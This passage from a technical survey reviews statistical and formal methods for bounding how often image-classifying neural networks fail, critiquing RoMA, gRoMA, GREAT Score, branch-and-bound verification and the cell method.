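Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking the event into a chain of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). For an input x' in the region, let s(x') be the score of the strongest rival class minus the score of the class predicted at the region's centre. The network's answer changes when s(x') rises above 0.

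The procedure starts with, say, 1,000 random images from the region. It sets a first level, L1, so that a tenth of them have s above L1. It keeps those 100 images, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy by many small random steps. It rejects any step that leaves the region or takes s back below L1. The moved copies approximate a random sample of the images above L1, and their top tenth sets the next level, L2. This continues until a level reaches 0. The estimate is the product

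q = P(s > L1) · P(s > L2 | s > L1) · … · P(s > 0 | s > last level).

Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to 10^−9. With 100 steps per copy, the estimate takes about 800,000 runs of the network, compared with three billion for plain sampling. If the copies were independent, the typical error would be about 28% of the true value.

The copies are not independent, though, because they descend from the same few images and may not have moved far. The binomial bound holds for any finite sample, while the usual confidence interval for splitting holds only approximately, when there are many images and the random steps mix well. Splitting can also underestimate the probability without any sign of error. This happens when the images that change the answer form a small isolated set surrounded by low values of s, so that moving towards higher s leads elsewhere. Plain sampling avoids this problem because each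 sample lands in the set with the set's own probability, whatever the values of s around it.

Levy and Katz group this work with importance sampling, which draws more images from areas where failures seem likely and weights the images to correct for this. They object that a few images with large weights can ruin the estimate. That objection does not apply to splitting, because every image within a round has the same weight.

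### RoMA and the runner-up score

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) extrapolates from a few hundred to a few thousand random images. For each image, it records the runner-up score, which is the highest confidence the network gives to any class other than the centre's. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed a threshold, even if no sampled image exceeded it.

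In the worked example, Levy and Katz drew 10,000 altered versions of one CIFAR-10 photograph within a radius of 0.04, or about ten brightness levels. The runner-up scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of 95.91%.

This score does not measure how often the answer stays the same, because it depends on a confidence threshold. Levy and Katz use the threshold because they assume that a safety-critical system warns its operator when confidence is low. A class with more than half of the confidence is always the network's answer. The wrong class has a mean confidence of 0.499 and passes one half for about 49% of the altered images, so the network would fail on about half of them in a car that acts on every answer.

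The scores are usually not normal. RoMA checks them with the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, and only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images passed. For the others, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transform:

y = (x^λ − 1) / λ, or ln x if λ = 0.

A program chooses λ to make the transformed scores as close to normally distributed as possible, and RoMA tests them again. If they fail, RoMA returns no result. In one example with λ = 0.534, the threshold was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.01%, although the score printed in the paper corresponds to 0.02%.

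At radius 0.04, RoMA returned a result for 90.48% of the test images, using 1,000 altered versions of each. The full run took 37 minutes. RoMA failed to return a result more often at small and large radii. The average failure probability was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. These averages leave out the images without a result, which may include some of the least stable ones.

Levy and Katz argue that the normality test ensures that the scores are sound, but passing it only means that the sample shows no clear departure from normality. A failure probability of 10^−6 corresponds to a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of 1,000 rarely contains more than a few scores over three standard deviations above it. If a pocket of confident errors has probability 10^−5 in the region, ten times the target, a sample of 1,000 misses it 99% of the time, and the test then cannot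 detect it. Even if the scores are normal, an ordinary sampling error of 2% in the standard deviation can change the estimated failure probability by more than half.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose RoMA as a tool for regulators and acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. If a region's scores are not normally distributed, they suggest redefining the region until the scores are, and flagging the rest as uncertified. The resulting estimate describes inputs that the engineers chose partly because the method works on them.

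### Bounds that hold with certainty

Verifiers can also bound the failure probability itself. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, adapt the bound-and-cut procedure from ordinary verification. Their algorithm starts with the whole region as one box and the trivial statement that q lies between 0 and 1. It then repeats a loop:

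1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Bound the network's margin over each of them.
3. If the margin is positive throughout a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound on q. If it is negative throughout, add the probability to the lower bound.
4. Cut the remaining boxes in two and return them to the list.

Suppose the network has one input x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the margin is 0.7 − x, so the true q is 0.3. The margin changes sign in the full range, so the algorithm cuts the range at 0.5. The left half is safe, which lowers the upper bound to 0.5. The algorithm then cuts the right half at 0.75. The network always fails above 0.75, so q is at least 0.25. After halving the piece from 0.5 to 0.75, the algorithm has shown that q lies between 0.25 and 0.375.

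The true value lies between the bounds at every stage, not just at some confidence level, so engineers can stop at any time. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the bounds converge under mild conditions. The distribution can be non-uniform, as long as there is a formula for the probability of a box. Their implementation does not account for rounding errors in these probabilities.

They tested the algorithm on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. On 125 problems about the stability of the advice under small changes, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with the 33 minutes reported for an earlier tool on faster hardware. They also bounded how often some of the networks violate a safety property over a range of encounters. For one network, the lower and upper bounds were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds,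 and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact method took almost nine hours to compute the true value, 1.43%.

When failures are rare, guaranteed bounds are less precise than statistical ones. For another network, the statistical tool ε-ProVe took one second to give an upper bound of 0.00%, to two decimals, at 99.9% confidence. The algorithm's guaranteed upper bound was still 1.15% after a minute. To prove that q is below 10^−6, the algorithm would have to classify inputs that make up all but a millionth of the region's probability.

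The number of inputs is the other limit. On a benchmark from US census data, the algorithm solved a problem with seven input variables in under 30 minutes but did not finish one with eight within an hour. Making a network wider or deeper made little difference. For a picture with 3,072 values, cutting every value's range once would create 2^3,072 boxes. The algorithm therefore suits regions that a few physical quantities describe. For haze, for example, engineers could add the haze formula as an extra layer in front of the network, so the algorithm would cut only the range of the haze strength.

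### Probably approximately correct verification

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, distinguish three kinds of claim about a region. Formal verification proves a property for every input. Probabilistic verification, as Boetius and colleagues practise it, proves that the property holds with probability at least 1 − α. Probably approximately correct (PAC) verification, which includes the zero-failure rule, establishes the same bound with confidence 1 − β instead of certainty.

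Liu and colleagues verify YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, by checking whether a known object stays detected when the picture changes slightly. They estimate that even basic bounding techniques could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for pictures of 640 by 640 pixels, so they sample instead.

They first draw random altered pictures and record how far each output number moves from its original value. These largest movements define a box in the output space. A second random sample shows by what factor to enlarge the box so that it contains every output in that sample. They prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the enlarged box then holds the output for at least a share 1 − α of the region, provided that the second sample has at least

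2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

pictures. A solver then checks whether the detector's last step, which discards overlapping boxes, keeps a correct box for every output in the enlarged box. If it finds a bad output, the researchers estimate how close the network can come to it. They then cut the unreachable surroundings out of the box and try again.

For α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the formula requires about 21,200 pictures, which seems more than necessary. The second sample determines only one number, the enlargement factor. This factor can be too small for more than a share α of the region only if no picture in the sample came from that part. The probability of that is at most (1 − α)^n, so about 3,000 pictures would be enough.

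The engineers could also answer the original question directly by running the whole detector on the same 3,000 pictures and checking that it still found the object in each. With the enlarged box, they can check other requirements on the output without drawing a new sample.

### How accurate RoMA's estimates are

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that computes the failure probability exactly by repeatedly dividing the input space. On six small synthetic networks, RoMA's estimate was always within one percentage point of the exact value. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, and Exact Count took between four minutes and an hour.

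On the 300-neuron aircraft networks, Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours, while RoMA returned an estimate in under 16 minutes. Levy and Perl later described the agreement to within 1% as a result for these aircraft networks, but there was no exact value to compare with. The bounds of Boetius and colleagues offer a partial check, since they cover the same five networks and the same safety property:

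| Aircraft network | RoMA's failure probability | Certain bounds after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,1 | 0.82% | 0.17% to 2.07% |
| 2,3 | 1.76% | 1.00% to 2.68% |
| 2,4 | 1.04% | 0.04% to 2.06% |
| 2,5 | 1.91% | 0.35% to 3.13% |
| 2,7 | 2.79% | 1.27% to 4.31% |

All five estimates lie within the bounds, which is encouraging, though the bounds are two to three percentage points wide.

Agreement to within one percentage point is also easy to achieve at these failure rates. The six synthetic networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs. Counting failures among 10,000 random inputs gives a typical error of at most half a percentage point, without assuming normality. For one network, RoMA estimated a failure probability of 9.64%, while the exact value was 10.60%.

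A target of 10^−6 is 10,000 times smaller than one percentage point. If an estimate of zero can be off by one percentage point, the network might fail on one image in a hundred. For rare failures, the ratio between the estimate and the true value matters, and a comparison on networks that fail on a tenth of their inputs or more gives no evidence about it. Levy and colleagues' test with spelling mistakes has the same limitation. RoMA was within 0.2 percentage points of an exhaustive count even though the scores were not normal, but the failure rates were about 5% to 6%.

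Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system and a target of 10^−9 per operating hour. They say the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence. If the target applied to each image instead of each hour, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10^18 images. They give no measurements for a real braking network.

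### Uniform noise, rain and adversaries

All the sampling methods estimate a probability under a distribution that the engineers choose. Sampling uniformly from a norm ball changes each pixel value independently, so it is a reasonable model of sensor noise but not of an adversary.

The worst case within a ball can be far from what random noise typically produces. Suppose the margin changes linearly within the ball, and each of the picture's 3,072 values has the same influence, g. If every value moves by the full radius r in the direction that lowers the margin, the margin falls by 3,072 · g · r. Under uniform noise, the changes mostly cancel, and the margin has a standard deviation of only 32 · g · r. The worst case is therefore 96 standard deviations from the mean.

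If the network's margin at the centre is ten standard deviations, fewer than one random image in 10^21 changes the answer, so no feasible sample would contain one. But an adversary can change the answer by moving the image only about a tenth of the radius. Levy and Katz explicitly exclude malicious changes from their claims, and every estimate in this section that uses a random distribution has the same limit.

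Rain also differs from uniform noise in how much it shifts the average brightness of a patch. With a radius of two brightness levels, uniform noise typically shifts the average of a 100-value patch by about 0.1 levels. Raindrops, haze and dirt shift whole patches together, often by tens of levels, so the resulting images lie far outside the ball. Failure rates under uniform noise are therefore weak evidence of how the network performs in rain. A network can also handle haze but fail under much smaller changes, as with the road sign whose classification withstood haze but not a tiny change to each pixel.

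The binomial bound also works for rain if the engineers can draw random rainy versions of an image. If these come from a renderer, for instance, the bound applies to the renderer's rain, not necessarily to real rain. Levy and Perl propose separate regions for glare, lens damage and sensor noise in their braking example, weighted by how often each condition occurs. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averages the local estimates over many images of one class.

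A distribution over altered images also doesn't specify how often the alteration changes. Sensor noise changes with every frame, but a scratch stays on the lens. If one scratch in a thousand makes the network miss a certain red light, the failure probability under random scratches is 0.1%. In a fleet where every lens has one scratch, about one car in a thousand would miss that light on nearly every frame, and the other cars would almost never miss it.

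## From verified test points to the next input

Certificates and failure estimates for single regions rarely apply to the next camera image. But the engineers can use random sampling to estimate how likely the verifier would be to succeed on that image if they ran it, even when the image resembles none of the tested ones.

### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Suppose the network, verifier, radius and time limit are fixed. An image passes if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves, within the time limit, that the classification is stable in the ball of that radius around the image. Let v be the probability that an image drawn from the input distribution passes. If the test images are independent draws from that distribution, the number that pass follows a binomial distribution. In the red-light example, 8,000 of 10,000 images passed, so v is at least 0.793 at 95% confidence.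 As in an opinion poll, random sampling makes it possible to estimate the pass rate for the whole distribution, including images that were not tested.

Verification papers report the share of test images that pass as "certified accuracy". As Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees*, researchers often overlook that this figure estimates a probability, even when every certificate behind it is a proof. Certificates give a lower bound on the share of images that are correctly classified and stable. Attacks give an upper bound, because a failed attack does not prove that an image is stable.

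The gap is wide for the first CIFAR-10 network, where 66.04% of the test images are certified and 6.58% are undecided. The true share for the test set therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. Sampling error widens this range to between about 65.2% and 73.4% for all images from the same source, with at least 90% confidence.

These bounds assume independent test images that played no part in training the network or choosing the verifier's settings.

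### What certificates add to an ordinary test

The red-light engineers counted 100 errors, so the failure probability is below about 0.012. Certificates cannot lower this bound. The network correctly classifies every image that passes the check, so the bound on v shows only that the network fails on at most 20.7% of unchanged images. Even if the verifier had certified all 9,900 correct answers, the engineers would still have 100 errors and the same bound of 0.012.

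The certificates do bound the effect of small changes, which an ordinary test does not. With probability at least 0.793, the network classifies the next image correctly and no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel alters its answer. If such changes don't affect the true label, an adversary who can make any of them can cause errors on at most 20.7% of images.

The ordinary test covers normal sensor noise, because the camera added that noise to the test images. The certificates are relevant to small changes absent from the test, such as those from a later batch of cameras, new compression software or an attacker.

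If the changes are random, the red-light engineers can test their effect directly. Mu and Lim define "tower robustness" as the probability that a network is right on a random image from the ball around a random input. They show that this equals ordinary accuracy on images with added noise, and that certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on it. The engineers could add random noise once to each test image and count the errors, which would estimate tower robustness to within about one percentage point.

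Mu and Lim's own procedure is less direct. It tests whether the failure probability in each ball is at most a tolerance κ, then uses the share of balls that pass, s, to bound tower robustness. Apart from a correction for wrong test results, the bounds are (1 − κ)·s and 1 − κ·(1 − s). For s = 80% and κ = 1%, tower robustness could be anywhere from 79.2% to 99.8%.

### Linking confidence to a guaranteed radius

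The 0.793 is an average over all images, but the network also outputs a confidence for each one. Blohm and colleagues use this confidence to estimate how large a change can be without altering the network's answer.

The method starts with a robustness oracle, which is any procedure that takes an image and returns its radius, the distance to the nearest image for which the network gives a different answer. Blohm and colleagues treat each image's radius and the network's confidence on it as a point in a plane called the quality space.

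For a chosen radius ρ and confidence κ, a counterexample is an image with a confidence of at least κ and a radius below ρ. In the plane, the counterexamples fill a corner extending towards smaller radii and higher confidences. If the engineers chose ρ and κ in advance and found no sampled image in that corner, the zero-failure rule would bound its probability. But they want to choose ρ and κ after seeing the results, and one of the infinitely many possible corners may be empty by chance even though its probability is substantial.

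To rule this out, the method needs an ε-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every corner whose probability is ε or more.

The number of images this takes depends on how flexibly corners can separate points. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of points from which corners can pick out every subset. For corners it is 2. For example, if one image has radius 1 and confidence 0.7 and another has radius 3 and confidence 0.9, some corner contains both, some corner contains neither, and each image lies in a corner without the other. This is impossible with three images, because any corner that contains the image with the largest radius and the image with the lowest confidence must contain all three.

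The dimension stays at 2 however many pixels, classes or neurons there are, because the corners only involve radius and confidence. A random sample of s images is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ 2/(ε · ln 2) · [ln(1/δ) + 2·ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))].

The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the VC dimension. The proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. A probable corner would have to contain no points from the first sample but many from the second, which is very unlikely if the points are assigned to the two samples at random. Corners can divide the 2s points in at most (2s)² ways, so the proof adds up the small probabilities over that many cases.

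For ε = 10^−4 and δ = 0.005, the formula requires 989,534 images. The zero-failure rule would need about 53,000 for a single corner chosen in advance, so choosing the corner afterwards takes almost 19 times as many images.

### The theorem and the lookup table

A small probability for a corner means little if the network is almost never that confident. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to find a confidence κ_max that at least a share p_min of all images exceed. With p_min = 0.01 and a sample of 989,534 images, about 13,100 sampled images must exceed κ_max, rather than 9,895 (1%), to allow for sampling error.

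Their main theorem combines the two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the following holds for every radius ρ and every confidence κ up to κ_max. If the sample contains no counterexample for ρ and κ, then

P(radius < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min.

The δ here covers both parts, so an overall δ of 0.01 leaves 0.005 for the ε-net. With ε = 10^−4 and p_min = 0.01, the bound is 1%.

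Each confidence maps to the smallest radius among the sampled images that are at least as confident. This is the largest radius without a counterexample. The invented sample of four images below illustrates the map, with radii in brightness levels.

| Confidence | Radius of this image | Radius in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.97 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

A new image with confidence 0.95 gets a radius of 3, since that is the smallest radius among the images with confidence 0.95 or more. The theorem bounds the failures among all images above 0.95 taken together, and those close to 0.95 may fail more often than the rest. For a single new image, Blohm and colleagues prove that the probability of its radius being smaller than the map's value is below ε times the number of steps in the map. Their maps had between 3 and 60 steps, so at ε = 10^−4 this probability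 is at most 0.6%.

The oracle compares the network's answers only with each other, so it needs no image labels, but the guarantee covers only stability, not correctness. Engineers who have labels could set the radius of every wrong answer to zero, and the same theorem would then cover correctness too. However, a single wrong answer with a confidence of 0.98 would reduce the map to zero for every confidence up to 0.98.

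With only 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the red-light engineers could get ε down to about 0.7%. They can get a much lower figure if they keep to the one radius they verified. Let T be the highest confidence among the 2,000 images that failed the check. The probability that the next image has a confidence above T and fails is below 0.03% at 95% confidence, because otherwise the sample would probably have contained such an image. If 4,000 of the test images lie above T, fewer than 0.08% of images above T fail, with at least 90% confidence. This figure is low because the engineers select confident answers, which they could also do in an ordinary test. It also depends on the network making no very confident errors, because a single one would raise T so high that hardly any images would lie above it.

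### Tests of the method

Blohm and colleagues tested their method on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two main oracles. The first, projected gradient descent, is an attack that takes small steps away from the image until the network's answer changes. The second, auto_LiRPA, is a verification program that computes provable bounds. Because proofs take longer than attacks, they relaxed the parameters for auto_LiRPA to ε = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, which requires 31,635 images and gives a bound of 5% instead of 1%.

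They then checked each map against 10,000 test images not used to build it. In 211 of 230 trials, the test images were consistent with the guarantee.

| Network | Parameters | Oracle | Consistent trials | Minutes per run, ordinary training | Minutes per run, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 39,000 | Verifier | 50 of 50 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 1.7 million | Verifier | 28 of 30 | 245 | 246 |
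| Small network, MNIST | 39,000 | Attack | 44 of 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 272,000 | Attack | 42 of 50 | 4.5 | 133 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 9.5 million | Attack | 47 of 50 | 39 | 308 |

All runs used one desktop computer with a single graphics card.

The 19 inconsistent trials are 8% of the total, although the method allows a failure rate of 1%. Blohm and colleagues trace most of them to two groups of networks and suspect that the images sampled for these networks differed from the true distribution. Outside these groups, 5 of 180 trials were inconsistent. Chance also contributes, because a violation rate of one in 10,000 is hard to measure on 10,000 test images.

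The sampling was a larger weakness. Nobody has a million independent CIFAR-10 photographs, so the researchers added random noise to the 10,000 they had held back from training, using each about 99 times. If one photograph in 10,000 is of a kind that the network handles badly, a set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and noisy copies of the set won't add any. Blohm and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may weaken the guarantee. A manufacturer with a fleet could collect a million independent images and would not need to label them.

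### Why the oracle must be a verifier

An attack that changes the answer at a distance of five levels shows that the true radius is at most five. The attack may have missed a closer counterexample, so an attack-based oracle can overestimate the radius, and the error carries over to the map. With such an oracle, the theorem bounds how often this particular attack would succeed within the stated radius on new images, not how often a counterexample exists there. The consistency check cannot reveal the difference because it uses the same oracle to measure the test images.

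A verifier such as auto_LiRPA may fail to prove that an answer is stable at a radius where it is, but apart from software bugs and rounding, the radius it proves is never larger than the true one. So if at most 5% of confident images have a proven radius below ρ, at most 5% have a true radius below ρ. Only the verifier-based results are sound in this sense, and the largest network they cover has 1.7 million parameters. The researchers also tried Marabou, an exact verifier, but ran only limited tests because it took so much computing time.

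### Averaging over a class

gRoMA, by Levy and colleagues, extends RoMA's estimate for one image to a whole class. It draws images of the class, estimates for each the probability that random changes leave its answer intact, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the distance between this average and the true one. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, averages over 100 images per class ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. Each class took less than 21 minutes.

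The guarantee is weaker than it looks. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that contains every possible score, and since the scores are probabilities, that range is 0 to 1. With 100 images, the probability that the true average is more than 0.05 below the sample average could then be as high as 61%. About 600 images per class would reduce this limit to 5%. Levy and colleagues instead set the range at five standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives a limit below 0.16% for every class. A rare image with a very low score would lie outside this range and invalidate the bound, and a safety assessment most needs to account for such images.

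gRoMA also skips images that the network misclassifies. The tested network was wrong on 6.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which does not lower the averages. In the emergency braking proposal by Levy and Perl, the procedure samples only correctly classified images of pedestrians, so a pedestrian whom the network misses never enters the calculation. For aeroplanes, Levy and colleagues chose pictures of one airliner type that also appears in the training data, so that average does not describe aeroplanes in general.

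### Images from a generative model

Some researchers generate the images they need. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, draw images from a generative model and compute a score for each:

√(π/2) · max(score of the true class − highest other score, 0).

The class scores lie between 0 and 1, so the result is at most 1.25. Li, Chen and Ho present the average as a certified lower bound on the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The calculation runs the network once per image and was 800 to 2,000 times faster than a standard set of attacks.

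The paper's formula for the sampling error requires 32e · ln(2/δ)/ε² images for a margin of ε. With the 500 images used in the paper and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.80, which is larger than the scores of all 17 CIFAR-10 networks tested (0.11 to 0.58). Hoeffding's inequality would reduce the margin to about 0.08. An average is also a poor guide to the next image's radius, since an average of 0.5 could mean that half the images have a radius of 1 and the other half have a radius of 0.

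The more serious problem is that the score is not a valid certificate for the image. The proof uses a theorem about functions averaged over Gaussian noise. Here the noise is the generator's input, so the theorem limits how much the average changes when that input shifts. Li and colleagues apply the limit to changes in the finished image, which the theorem does not cover. The formula shows the problem because it uses only the class scores at one point. An ordinary network can classify an image with near-total confidence and still classify it differently after an invisible change, and the formula would give that image a radius close to 1.25.

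All 17 networks had some resistance to attacks, and their average GREAT Scores were below the average distances at which an attack succeeded. Ranking the networks by score gave much the same order as a public benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The correlation rose to 0.90 after the researchers rescaled the class scores to match attack results. Rescaling raised one network's score from 0.11 to 0.91 without changing any of its answers. GREAT Score is therefore useful for comparing networks, but it does not guarantee a radius for the next image.

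### Images from a probabilistic program

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program, which generates images through explicit random choices, such as the strokes that make up a handwritten character. For each generated image, the method estimates the probability that a random small change alters the network's answer, and accepts the image if this probability is at most a tolerance t. The result is the share of acceptable images for each value of t.

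If the researchers could determine exactly whether each image is acceptable, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error in this share at about five percentage points for 800 images, with 95% confidence. But the probabilities are often far too small for plain sampling, and multilevel splitting takes about 100 seconds per image. Their method, ACE, therefore applies splitting to only 60 of the 800 images. For the others, it estimates the probability from 200 random changes by assuming that the network's margin is normally distributed, then corrects the estimate with a regression line fitted to the 60.

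| Method | Images | Seconds | Acceptable at t = 10^−5 | At t = 10^−10 | At t = 10^−15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting only | 70 | 7,262 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| ACE | 800 | 6,878 | 95.0% | 86.4% | 73.5% |

The figures are averages over 30 repetitions. ACE's results varied much less between repetitions. The researchers take this as a sign of accuracy because they consider both methods unbiased. However, the averages at t = 10^−15 differ by about three standard errors, so at least one method is probably biased there. The statistical guarantee does not cover errors from the normal assumption or the regression.

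The tests used 28-by-28-pixel handwritten characters, for which cognitive scientists had already written a good program. A program for street scenes would be much harder to write. Li, Zhao and colleagues also want the program to produce only images well away from the true boundaries between classes, so that every image has a clear label. Such a program would leave out the frames in which a red light slowly emerging from haze crosses one of these boundaries.

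## Adding up regions into one failure probability

The red-light engineers may by now have proofs for some inputs, estimated failure rates for others and no evidence for the rest. An assessor wants a single failure probability per input, p. To calculate it, the engineers have to weight each piece of evidence by how often the inputs it covers occur in operation.

### Covered and uncovered inputs

Every input lies either inside a verified region or outside all of them, and so does every input that the network gets wrong. The failure probability therefore has two parts:

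p = e + u · q.

Here e is the probability that the next input lies in a verified region and gets the wrong answer, u is the uncovered mass, and q is the failure probability among inputs outside the verified regions. Nobody knows the three values exactly, but p grows with each of them, so upper bounds on all three give an upper bound on p:

p ≤ e_max + u_max · q_max.

For example, if the network is provably right on 95% of inputs and fails on at most 1% of the others, p is at most 0 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%. Without evidence about those other inputs, the engineers have to set q_max to 1, and p could be as high as 5%.

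Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for p from proofs alone when the input distribution is known. Their program samples points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and uses regression trees fitted to these samples to divide the input space into pieces. It then keeps refining the pieces, giving priority to the probable ones. If the pieces proven safe hold 93% of the probability and those proven unsafe hold 2%, p lies between 2% and 7%. The width of this range is the probability of the undecided pieces.

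*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) computes statistical bounds on a network's error given proofs that the network classifies whole neighbourhoods of test points correctly. For photographs, these proofs would tighten the bounds very little, because balls of the usual radius around test images contain almost none of the images a camera records.

### Sharing the confidence among the terms

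If the bounds on e, u and q are wrong with probability at most δ1, δ2 and δ3, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most δ1 + δ2 + δ3, even if they all come from the same data. To claim the sum at 95% confidence, the engineers have to choose values of δ1, δ2 and δ3 that add up to at most 5%, using zero for any term whose bound they have proved.

The red-light network shows what this costs. The engineers run the verifier on every new image and count an image as covered if it gets a certificate. In the earlier example, 8,025 of the 10,000 images had certificates, 25 of them with a wrong answer. Giving each term a third of the 5% produces these bounds:

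| Term | Count | Upper bound at 98.3% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| e, certified but wrong | 25 of 10,000 | 0.38% |
| u, without a certificate | 1,975 of 10,000 | 20.6% |
| q, wrong among those without a certificate | 75 of 1,975 | 4.8% |

Together, the bounds for the separate parts put p below about 1.4%, while counting all 100 errors at once gave a bound of 1.2% from the same images. Splitting a sample into parts adds no information and loosens the bound somewhat. It helps only if the engineers can prove a bound on one of the terms or estimate it with less work than labelling random images.

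### Directing tests at the uncovered part

Suppose proofs show that the network is correct throughout the covered part, so that e = 0 and p = u · q. If u is 0.05, showing that p is below a target of 10^−6 requires showing that q is below 10^−6 / 0.05 = 2 × 10^−5. Under the zero-failure rule, this takes 3 / (2 × 10^−5) = 150,000 tests without a failure, all drawn from the uncovered part. In general, the proofs reduce the number of tests needed from about 3/p to about 3u/p, where p is the target.

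If the engineers draw inputs as they occur in operation, they still need 3 million failure-free tests. About 2.85 million of these fall in regions where the proofs already rule out failure, so only the other 150,000 provide evidence about q.

The work saved depends on where the tests come from. If a simulator can generate uncovered inputs in their natural proportions, the engineers run 150,000 tests instead of 3 million. If the images come from a fleet of cars, the engineers still have to record about 3 million, but a program can discard the covered ones, so people label only 150,000.

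*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) derives the same reduction in testing for ordinary software. If symbolic reasoning proves the program correct except on inputs with total probability w, the number of test runs falls by a factor of 1/w. For a target of 10^−9, sampling alone takes about three billion runs. If w is below the target, no tests are needed. The calculation assumes that the input distribution is known exactly.

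When engineers estimate u, they can reduce the number of tests needed by dividing the 5% allowed error unequally between u and q. Suppose 500 of 10,000 unlabelled images fall outside the verified regions. With an equal split, the bound on u is about 5.4%, and meeting the target takes about 200,000 tests. With 0.1% for u and 4.9% for q, the bound on u rises to 5.7%, but the number of tests falls to about 173,000. A single failure during testing raises the number of tests required by more than half, from about 3u/p to 4.74u/p.

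The assumption that e = 0 is hard to satisfy. If people mislabel one covered image in 10,000 and the network repeats the mistake, e is 10^−4, which is 100 times the target. More testing outside the regions cannot reduce e.

Proofs that start from physical states avoid the labelling problem. For the laser-based sign classifier described earlier, Yang and Rinard proved that the classifier's answer is correct on 98.6% of the state space. If all states were equally likely, u would be 1.4%, and meeting a target of 10^−6 would take about 42,000 tests in the remaining states. But the proofs don't cover laser noise beyond five standard deviations, and the probability that at least one of the 1,024 readings exceeds this limit is about 0.06%. This alone makes e_max nearly 600 times the target. Extending the limit to seven standard deviations would reduce that probability to about three in a billion,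 but the verifier would have to handle wider boxes.

### The cell method

Instead of two parts, Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues divide the input space into m cells. If P_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and q_i is the failure probability inside that cell, then

p = P_1 · q_1 + P_2 · q_2 + … + P_m · q_m.

Their main example is the Siemens challenge mentioned earlier, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. The method has five steps:

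1. **Choose the cells.** Measure the smallest distance between data points with different labels, which is 0.004013 here, and choose a smaller cell width, 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. **Estimate the probability of each cell.** Place a smooth bump on every data point and average the bumps to get a probability density. Multiply the density at the cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016. Refitting the density to resampled versions of the data shows how uncertain the result is.
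3. **Estimate the failure rate of each cell.** Determine the cell's true label, draw random points in the cell, and count how often the network's answer differs from that label.
4. **Add up.** Multiply each cell's probability by its failure rate and sum the products.
5. **Calculate the variance.** Add P_i² · V(q_i) + q_i² · V(P_i) + V(P_i) · V(q_i) over all cells, where V is the variance of an estimate. The upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the total.

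The label in step 3 depends on the data in the cell. If all data points in a cell have the same label, the whole cell gets that label. If their labels differ, the method sets the failure rate to 1. If the cell contains no data, the network classifies random points in it, and the most common answer becomes the cell's true label. An invented example with four cells shows how much each kind can contribute:

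| Cell | Probability | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data, network always agrees | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled data, network sometimes disagrees | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| No data, label by vote | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Data with two different labels | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0148 |

If the vote in the third cell gives the wrong label, the network's true failure rate there is 0.98 instead of 0.02. The total is then 0.1012, almost seven times the estimate.

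### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state the assumptions behind the method explicitly:

1. Inputs with different true labels are at least some minimum distance apart (the r-separation discussed earlier), and the existing data suffice to estimate that distance.
2. The data are a random sample from the input distribution.
3. All points in a cell smaller than this distance have the same true label.
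4. In every cell, the network is more accurate than random guessing.
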